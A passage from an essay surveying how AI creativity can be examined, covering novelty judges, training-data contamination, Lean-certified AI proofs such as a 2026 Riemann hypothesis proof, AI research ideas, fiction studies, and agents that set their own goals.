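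More computation did not solve the problem either. A newer model with unlimited web searches cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and scored 78, 11 points lower. Two purpose-built novelty checkers scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary judge.

Sternlicht and colleagues also compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, as a developer might do to show progress. Rewording the judge's instructions changed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. Anyone who finds a smaller gain in novelty using a single judge prompt should check whether a differently worded prompt also shows it before reporting it.

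Other research suggests that models go wrong more in rating novelty than in explaining their ratings. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that models' explanations closely resemble those of human experts, but their novelty ratings differ significantly. The right rating is also hard to establish. In the benchmark from Lin, Peng and Fang's *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, the later paper in each of 15,000 pairs counts as the more novel one, so a routine paper from 2023 would rank above a landmark paper from 2015.

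Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, object that researchers usually validate novelty measures against citations or review scores, which reflect much besides novelty. They propose checking whether a measure behaves logically instead. For example, a paper's novelty score should fall if the paper itself is added to the earlier work it is compared with. A measure that fails this check is useless, but one that passes may still be wrong about real papers.

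An examiner might do better to ask human experts the narrower question of which earlier work is closest to an idea and how the idea differs from it. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) notes that experts find it easier to decide whether two ideas are similar than to explain why one is more novel. The experts' answer would make the reference set and the level of detail explicit, and others could challenge it by finding closer work.

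### Similar answers from different models

An idea that is rare among people can be common among models. GENIE cites two studies that found that different language models tend to produce similar outputs. Wenger and Kenett (2025) used creativity tests and compared the models' answers with people's, while Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared models with one another. Other researchers have attributed this similarity to the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

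An idea that is rare among people may still be common among AI models, so a high novelty score based on human answers can be misleading. Suppose one person in a thousand would think of a certain advertising slogan, but eight out of ten leading models suggest it. A psychologist scoring the slogan against human answers would call it highly original. If most agencies consult a model, a client may see the same slogan several times in a week. A measure that looks at one model at a time, such as semantic entropy, would not reveal the overlap, because a model can vary its own answers and still choose from the same set of answers as other models.

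The remedy is to include other models' answers in the reference set. The examiner would then have to record the date of the result, because each new model's answers add to what counts as already known.

### Contamination and training cutoffs

All these comparisons are doubtful if the model has already seen the answer, which is hard to rule out for famous discoveries. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from the history of science, including Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's aether theory, and two were made up. With the original names, the model chose correctly in 87 per cent of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing.

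Relativity was the exception. The model still chose correctly every time, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory under any variable names. Renaming the terms of an old discovery therefore does not make it safe to use as a test.

Demis Hassabis's proposed test, in which a model has to rediscover relativity, would remove the answer from the training data instead. It would also settle what belongs in Ritchie's inspiring set. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* gives the cutoff as 1911, four years before Einstein arrived at general relativity. Einstein had already published on how gravity affects light by then, so the model could read some of his early work on the theory.

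Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can find patterns and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain what one observes. If he is right, we should expect models to fail the test. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data. But failure by a model trained on text from before 1911 would not by itself prove Zahavy's point. Far less text survives from that period than a modern model trains on, and the model might just be weak at physics in general.

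Several teams trained or tested historical models in 2026, and their work shows how hard it is to establish that a cutoff holds. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak. The researchers also measured how difficult it was for the models to predict text about each event. The difficulty began to rise around the cutoff dates, as expected if the later material is mostly absent. Leaks may also affect correct answers about earlier events, because the model may have learned them from modern accounts that slipped into the collection.

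*Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies a similar check to a model of classical Chinese. The researchers took chronicles compiled after 1840 and measured the model's surprise at each year's entries. Surprise also rose in the later years for a model whose training data included one of the chronicles. A rise can therefore come from changes in the text as well as from missing knowledge, so it does not prove that the cutoff held.

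A cheaper approach is to instruct a modern model to answer using only what was publicly available before a given year. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) examines such prompts. They may be useful for historical questions, but they are a poor basis for a test of discovery, because an examiner could not tell whether the model had worked out relativity or remembered it.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 testing models on a recent discovery that they should not know about yet. Examiners could then test the commercial model itself rather than one trained specially for the test. They would have to keep finding new discoveries, since each one soon enters the training data, and check that no early draft or conference talk had already revealed it. Wolf wants to see whether the model starts asking the right questions, so examiners would also have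 to avoid revealing the answer in the prompt.

Ai2's *PreScience* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model receives the scientific record up to a certain date and must predict what comes next. Good forecasts would show that a model understands where a field is heading, but they would be weaker evidence of originality. The best forecast is often the obvious next step, and a brilliant idea that no scientist went on to have would count as a mistake.

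Open problems avoid most of these difficulties because they have no known answer to leak, and mathematicians can search the literature for an earlier solution. A result like the unit distance counterexample can be a theorem that no one in the field has published before, even if every technique in its proof is old.

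## Whether the worth of novel work can be checked

A new mathematical claim can be false, or true but not worth knowing. How well an examiner can rule this out depends on the field. A computer can check a proof line by line. Testing an idea for an experiment may take a researcher months, and the only way to find out whether a short story is good is to ask people who have read it.

### What Lean certifies

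Human referees have been unable to fully check long proofs before. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After years of review, the referees could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to computers, and translating the proof into a form computers could check took about 20 years of human work.

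The usual tool for such checks today is Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean, a mathematical statement acts as a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the program takes two numbers, 2k and 2m, and must return a number whose double is their sum. It returns k + m, together with the rule of arithmetic that makes 2k + 2m equal to 2(k + m). A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so a proof that no mathematician would have thought of is no harder to certify than one from a school textbook.

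The most extreme example so far dates from 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points at which a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, notes that no human has read it through. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

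1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth check matters because Lean has had bugs, and different programs are unlikely to share one. The first check is the only one a computer cannot do. Lean verifies that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to make sure that this statement is the real problem. Whoever checked this could be confident, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months before the proof. This meant that neither Alpöge nor Claude could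 have picked a wording that was easier to prove.

Other results have not had that safeguard. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, some of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, warns that such code needs testing before anyone relies on it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript settles an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, but it published the two together, and a hurried reader could take the code as a guarantee of the paper.

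OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had a similar mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. But OpenAI also withdrew three of its October manuscripts over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

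Even when the code matches the paper perfectly, the check certifies only that a result is correct, not that it is new or worth publishing. In September, Claude translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The theorem passes the check even though Wiles had already proved it in the 1990s. The theorem about even numbers also passes, though nobody would publish it.

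### Sorting the Erdős problems

Deciding whether a correct proof is new and whether it matters still takes people a lot of work. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) documented that work for Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it for errors and revises it. Companies tend to announce only their successes. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that the results of the period were scattered successes in a "sea of unreported failures". To avoid this selective reporting, the team ran Aletheia in December 2025 on all 700 problems then listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's questions, and reported every outcome.

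Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. Lean would have accepted a formal version of those 50. The team sorted the remaining 13 as follows.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known solution | 2 |
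| Partial solution | Found the first known answer to part of the problem | 2 |
| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution that someone had already published | 4 |
| Literature identification | Found a published solution that the database had missed | 5 |

Four new results from 700 problems is a rate of 0.6 per cent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives an earlier count of five new results and eight already in the literature, but one problem has since moved from the first group to the second. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, because further searching can lower the number of new results but not raise it. Earlier solutions can be very hard to find. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had answered Erdős's question. Another problem was almost identical to a question in a 2012 selection test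 for China's school olympiad team.

The rediscoveries deserve more credit than they get in the table. They may be what Boden calls P-creative, meaning new to the system, and a system that can work out a solution it has not seen shows the same ability whether or not someone else found it first. But it is hard to establish that the system had not seen the solution. The team searched Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

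Feng and colleagues also proposed rating every AI result on two separate scales. The first is for autonomy: H if the core mathematics came from people, C if people and the AI both made essential contributions, and A if it came essentially from the AI. The second is for significance:

- 0: suitable for an olympiad or as an exercise for doctoral students
- 1: new, but too slight for a research paper
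- 2: publishable in a respectable journal
- 3: a major advance, of the kind that the top five general journals publish
- 4: a landmark of a generation

The researchers rated three of the four Erdős results A0 and the fourth A1. Their best autonomous result, a calculation of certain constants in arithmetic geometry, got A2, though humans, not the AI, had posed the question. As of February, they knew of no autonomous result close to level 3.

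Keeping the scales separate prevents a common confusion, in which a company advertises a result as autonomous and readers take that to mean it is important. But no program checks ratings on the second scale the way Lean's kernel checks proofs. Feng and colleagues insist that only experts in the particular area can apply this scale. They made level 2 wide enough to cover most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to very influential ones, because finer distinctions would have been too subjective.

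### Whether solving open problems shows creativity

By the end of the year, the best results were clearly more than exercises. In May, an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, which held that n points can form at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs at unit distance. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the model's construction came from algebraic number theory, where few people would have looked for arrangements of points. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July, and a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

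*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also reports that the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 attempted problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of results, so every hundred attempts yielded about 18 manuscripts, or 9 families. These rates don't allow for errors, and about half of the results were unverified at the time.

Open problems are good test material because solving one is the easiest way to verify that work is both novel and interesting, as Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) notes. If specialists have tried and failed for decades to solve a problem, the answer is probably not in the literature, and their efforts show that they wanted it. The problem's history is therefore evidence, even before it is solved, that a solution would be novel and interesting, which Lean cannot check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical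 Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects unsolved problems whose answers are hard to find but which a simple program can check without Lean. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. An AI result of August 2026 was such a table with 668 rows. Finding one of that size was a long-standing problem, but a laptop can check it in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

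Others doubt that solving problems people have set shows creativity of the highest kind. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the mathematician Kasra Rafi and the security expert Bruce Schneier divided AI's mathematical results into two groups. Some are counterexamples that a model found by searching a huge space with good intuition, as with the Jacobian conjecture. Others apply known techniques where nobody had thought to use them, as with unit distances. Rafi and Schneier counted choosing the right direction and spotting an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. But they had not seen an AI build a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, and they thought a number theorist who had set out to refute the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded.

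The last point does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because specialists had been trying to prove it for 167 years. It is harder to say whether the rest of the argument holds. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. A new type of mathematics would refute Rafi and Schneier's claim, while a new connection would be an enormous example of what they already granted.

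The early evidence is mixed on whether the Riemann proof introduced new ideas or connected existing ones. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had toyed with. His first impression was that the November proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was deep theory-building and how much was existing technique. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used software to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof touches 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps cross from one field to another. It therefore seems to connect ideas extensively across fields,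 but Zador is not a mathematician, and the software sorted the steps largely by the names of files and theorems.

Alpöge's own account, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, suggests that he and Claude both contributed ideas. He describes the argument as descended from Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in a different setting. Stepanov's method needs a notion of multiplicity, meaning how many times over a function is zero at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge steered the work towards a simplified case that he understood. Ideas from that case led him and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain as long as the square root of the range of numbers under study, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of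 their chairs". His enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat because he works for the company that sells Claude, but he was also giving away credit for the most famous proof of the century. The result is presumably C4 on the scales that Feng and colleagues proposed.

The 2026 results are strong evidence of combinational and exploratory creativity, which the August essay never denied. It is unclear whether they include a transformational step, one that changes the terms of the subject, because people do not yet understand the largest result. Claude produced an explanation in ordinary language, but it ran to more than a quarter of a million pages and Alpöge declined to post it.

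Tao (2026) raised a different objection, which would stand even if the proof were full of new concepts. In *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech in October, he argued that solving problems was always a proxy for more valuable goals, and an accurate one only while proofs were scarce. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but are not the destination. In the past, anyone who solved a hard problem had almost certainly developed new understanding along the way, so the proof was good evidence of that understanding. A machine may solve the problem without giving anyone new understanding. Chollet made much the same complaint about chess programs, that an achievement that reveals a general ability in a person may not reveal it in a machine.

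Tao was talking about what mathematicians should value, not about whether AI is creative, and a system can do creative work that is bad for the profession. His argument still bears on certification, because if the worth of a proof lies in what people learn from it, a correct proof that nobody understands has only part of its worth so far. *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports that Tao, speaking at the symposium in the spring, suggested testing for the rest by seeing whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations" as they do for proofs. An examiner could ask an AI system to present its proof, take questions and provide a motivated explanation.

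De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, claiming that an argument is a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By that definition, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet. The definition seems to conflate whether a proof is correct with whether it helps people understand. If a mathematician published a readable version in 2028, Claude's output would become a proof without having changed, just as a pass in the Lovelace Test could lapse when the designers learned more. It is clearer to say that the proof is correct and that its value for understanding is still unknown.

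### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Outside mathematics, most new ideas have to be carried out before anyone can check their worth. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) first had reviewers rate ideas as written proposals. They recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language technology. Forty-nine wrote proposals, a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same topics, and 79 reviewers rated them without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The reviewers rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible.

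For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the team then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from a person or from the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which new reviewers rated blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality). The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

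The fall in the novelty scores is the most puzzling result, because testing an idea doesn't change how new it is. Perhaps the full papers made similarities to earlier work easier to see. Or perhaps the first reviewers scored the ideas as more novel partly because they sounded promising, and lowered those scores when the results were dull. In either case, an examiner who had certified the model based on its proposals would have relied on novelty scores that were too high.

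Forty-three projects is a small sample, and the model dates from 2024, so the gap may be smaller now. But the work needed to check proposals has hardly changed. At 100 hours each, those projects took at least 4,300 hours of skilled work, and a model can write 43 more proposals in about an hour. Tao argues more generally, in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, that the bottleneck has moved from having ideas to verifying and evaluating them.

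In some fields, machines can also do the checking. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a model's ideas about training language models into code and runs the experiments. Models that used the results to guide their search found a training method that scored 69.4 per cent on the team's test, compared with 48.0 per cent for a standard method. When the team instead trained a model to propose ideas that scored well, the average score rose but the best ideas did not improve, because the model settled on simple ideas that reliably worked. An automatic check of usefulness can therefore reduce novelty if developers train against it. Such a check also works only where a number captures what people want, so it can assess a training run but not a theory of history.

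### Fiction and expert readers

The worth of a story cannot be checked by experiment. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2024) tried to make expert judgement more systematic by breaking it into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned or the characters are complex. Ten experts in creative writing applied the tests to 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 from three language models. The magazine's stories passed about 85 per cent of the tests, while the models' stories passed between 9 and 30 per cent.

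In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked graduates of writing programmes and recent AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the team trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages. The odds ratio for writing quality, where a figure below 1 favours people and one above 1 favours the AI, rose from 0.13 to 1.87.

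Besides the age of the models, the two studies differ in their tasks. The first used whole stories, while the second used 450-word passages, which are too short to show whether a plot holds together. The task in the second study was also imitation, which is close to the opposite of novelty because a passage that matched its author more closely departed less from that author's books. The second study shows that a model can write prose that experts admire, and so can produce useful work, but that work was not very original.

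Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon attribute the reversal largely to the removal of stylistic quirks, such as a high density of clichés, that give away ordinary AI prose. Disliking clichés is a sound literary judgement. But if readers had been using them to recognise a machine and then marking it down, some of the low scores in earlier studies may have reflected who wrote the story. An examiner cannot easily tell whether a low score reflects dislike of the clichés or of machine authorship. Using language models as judges would not help, since in the 2024 study their verdicts did not track the experts' at all.

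### Why the most novel work is hard to certify

Experts have trouble judging novel work even when no machine is involved. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 medical researchers score 15 research proposals each. A proposal counted as more novel the more it combined topics that earlier papers had not combined. Highly novel proposals got systematically lower scores.

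Reviewers' caution about novel work could be a bias or a sound guess that unusual projects tend to fail. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, offer evidence that it is partly both. They examined research articles published in 2001 across all the sciences and called a paper novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Citation counts varied more among highly novel papers than among others. Highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1 per cent in the long run, but less likely to be highly cited in their first few years, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A cautious reviewer may therefore judge the typical novel paper correctly but badly underrate the best ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of worth, but the delay in recognition would be a problem for any examiner who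 has to decide within a year or two.

A better theory can at first fit the data less well than the one it replaces. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with Tao, Patel points out that Copernicus's model, with the planets on circular orbits around the sun, predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older model with the earth at the centre. A panel in the 1540s that scored theories by their predictions would have rejected Copernicus's. The sun-centred model became the more accurate one some sixty years later, when Johannes Kepler discovered that the orbits are ellipses.

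Where people judge worth, the most novel work is probably the hardest to certify. Experts assess new work by standards they learned from earlier work, and the further something departs from that work, the less useful those standards are. Mathematics is an exception because Lean's standard of correctness does not depend on what anyone has seen before. Strangers could certify the Riemann proof within a day, even though its own author did not fully understand it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

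This exception is limited. The certifiers could compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement that people had already written down and vetted, but a system that invented a new branch of mathematics would supply its own definitions, with no earlier statement to check them against. De Moura told the Stanford symposium that people will still have to check whether definitions capture a paper's intended meaning. If a machine had proposed negative numbers before anyone used them, Lean could have confirmed that their rules were consistent with ordinary arithmetic, but not that they were useful, since it would have confirmed the same consistency for any number of systems that nobody has ever needed.

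## Whether a system's own goals can be detected

Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but this is not evidence that it can set its own goals, because people chose the problem. Mathematicians had stated the hypothesis before it was proved, whereas an examiner looking for a system's own goals cannot write down in advance what to look for. Some researchers build systems designed to generate goals, while others give an ordinary language model no task and record what it does.

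### How an autotelic agent works

Autotelic agents (from the Greek words for "self" and "end") generate their own training goals. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact code for the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm with a block on a table, z could be the coordinates of a spot on the table, and R could give a reward of 1 if the block is within a centimetre of that spot and 0 otherwise.

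The agent repeats a loop:

1. It observes the scene and picks a goal.
2. It tries to reach the goal and stores a record of what happened.
3. It calculates its own reward using R.
4. It uses the reward to improve its behaviour.
5. It updates its rule for picking goals.

The agent can also learn from failures. If the arm tries to move the block to the left corner and the block ends up in the middle, the agent can relabel the attempt as a success at "move the block to the middle".

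To pick goals well, the agent has to avoid wasting practice on those that are trivial or impossible. Many agents therefore favour goals on which they are making progress. One rule in the survey values each type of goal at

v = (1 − SR) × LP,

where SR is the current success rate and LP is the size of the recent change in it. Suppose the robot arm has four types of goal.

| Type of goal | Earlier success | Current success | v |
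|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the block | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Push the block to a spot | 30% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Stack the block on another | 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Lift a block that is glued down | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The agent will mostly practise pushing, then turn to stacking when its pushing stops improving. Because LP counts falls in performance as well as rises, the agent will also return to a skill it is losing.

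Such an agent sets its own goals in a fairly weak sense. It chooses which spot on the table to aim for, but in most of the systems that Colas and colleagues review, an engineer decided what kind of thing a goal could be. Other systems learn this from experience, but can usually choose only goals within the range of what they have already encountered. An agent called IMAGINE goes further by recombining phrases from earlier goals into new goals.

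Whether a system counts as autotelic can depend on which parts one includes in it. The game-playing program Agent57 adjusts the balance between two kinds of reward before each round, and its developers never described this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 counts as autotelic if one includes the adjusting mechanism in the agent.

### Why autotelic agents are hard to evaluate

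Engineers can easily score most systems that learn from rewards because they wrote the reward before training began. An autotelic agent, which sets its own goals, may learn skills that nobody listed. Colas and colleagues consider this perhaps its most interesting feature, and they suggest several proxies for evaluating such agents.

An examiner can test an agent on held-out goals, which it had no chance to practise. This shows whether its skills generalise, but the examiner picks the goals, so the score is biased towards whatever the examiner considers relevant. For example, an agent that had taught itself to spin blocks on their corners would get no credit for it if none of the chosen goals involved that skill.

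The examiner can also use breadth as a proxy, by measuring how much of a maze the agent has explored or counting the interesting things it has done with objects. But an agent that wanders at random for long enough will also cover a maze, and somebody has to decide which interactions are interesting.

Colas and colleagues would ideally like people to interact with a trained agent, set it goals and find out what it is good at. This can reveal skills that no checklist includes. But it is slow and subjective, which makes it hard to compare systems, and people may overlook a skill they don't recognise as one.

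These proxies measure what the agent has learned to do, so a robot that engineers had trained on a long list of tasks might score just as well. To find out where the goals came from, an examiner has to look inside the agent and check whether its goal generator produces goals outside the range of its training, as the survey also suggests.

### Goals that look human

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied the goals themselves. They showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each of them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system, using only what was in the room. People could explore the room, try out their game and revise it. Of 192 people contacted, 114 finished, and 98 usable games remained after the team removed duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules.

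The team then translated every game by hand into a small programming language. Each program defines what the player has to do and how to score it, and may include a setup and an ending. In a game of throwing balls into a bin, for example, the player must hold a ball, the ball must then move without the player holding it, and it must end up in the bin. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone's play to calculate the score.

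Writing the games as programs made it possible to count their parts. The five most common structures accounted for almost half of all occurrences, while 63 of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People also relied on physical common sense. For example, nobody proposed stacking balls.

To generate new games, the team first needed a measure of how human-like a program is. They described each program by 89 features, such as its size and whether its parts relate to one another, and scored it with a weighted sum of those features. To set the weights, they made many damaged copies of the human games by replacing random pieces of code, then adjusted the weights until the originals scored higher than the copies.

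A search program then looked for games with high scores. It kept an archive divided into niches by type of game, and repeatedly picked a game, changed it at random and scored the result. The new game entered the archive if its niche was empty or if it scored higher than the game already there. The search produced 2,000 games, half of which scored higher than the median human game.

One hundred new participants rated games on five-point scales without knowing each game's source. Each person saw three human games, three "matched" games from niches that also contained a human game, and three "unmatched" games from niches that did not. The table shows how much higher the human games scored, adjusted for differences between raters and between individual games.

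| Rating | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Understandable | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |

Ratings of human and matched games did not differ statistically significantly on any of the seven scales, which included how fun a game was to watch, how difficult it was and how much it helped people learn about the room. People rated the unmatched games as clearly less human-like, less fun and harder to understand, but the difference in creativity ratings could be due to chance.

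Davidson and colleagues call the matched games "indistinguishable" from human ones, which is slightly too strong. Raters agreed poorly with one another, and the margin of error for human-likeness allows a true gap of about 0.7 points. The matched games also resemble human games partly because they were matched to them by niche, although the team checked that they were not simply copies.

The study tests whether the goals look human, not whether the system holds them. The search program never plays its games or prefers one to play. A novelist can similarly write convincing resolutions for a character without intending to keep them. Human-likeness may even be the wrong thing to reward when looking for invention, because the unmatched games were further from anything people had proposed, and games that scored higher for human-likeness tended to be rated less creative.

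Language models can also write goals that people like. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 176 people and GPT-4o to invent ways to pass the time in a room. When the room contained another person, 58 per cent of the human tasks involved more than one player, compared with 29 per cent of GPT-4o's. Yet raters found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun than the human ones in the version where it received the participants' psychological profiles. The goal of producing tasks came from the experimenters, who had asked for them.

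Choosing among known goals is a different ability from setting new ones. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), 175 people and five models chose which of six potions to learn to brew. Most models favoured easy potions and returned to the same one more than people did, though Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people in both respects. Even a model that matched people perfectly would have shown only that it chooses among given goals as they do.

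### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory, a way to message a human operator and a prompt that read "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten cycles, keeping its notes between cycles. The agent started a project in seven of the 18 runs, ran experiments on itself in four, and philosophised about its own nature in seven. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its runs.

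Such consistency suggests that training largely determines what kind of goal a model sets. Szeider also kept the randomness of the models' word choices low, which may have contributed to the consistency, but Grok 4 showed all three patterns under similar settings. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which hinted at what to do.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) found stronger signs of training in a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. When told to propose its own tasks, the model wrote standard programming exercises: a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for perfect numbers. It also proposed a task again whenever it had failed to record that the task was done.

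The most detailed study so far is *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026). It ran 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each, on separate but identical simulated islands with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The island and the agent's working memory reset every hour, but the agent kept its written notes. Nobody gave it a task, and whenever it stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

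The agents built towers, climbed hills, bowled the rock at cubes and spelled out names. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeats. Another placed eight cubes around a monument and stated a plan to hop around the whole circle without touching the ground.

The agents also learned from these activities. When the researchers later asked them to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, they placed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for agents with no experience of the island.

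However, the researchers' instructions included a file that described the agents as naturally curious, easily bored and keen to explore. This gave the agents a general motive for finding something to do, though the instructions did not mention towers, bowling or hopping. The researchers also ran five agents without the file and with a shorter prompt, which is the better design for learning what the model does unprompted.

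An environment can also supply a motive. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents with limited lifespans gathered energy, reproduced and left written artefacts for later generations. They developed cooperative norms and a division of labour without a set objective, but needing energy to survive already gave them a reason to favour some actions over others.

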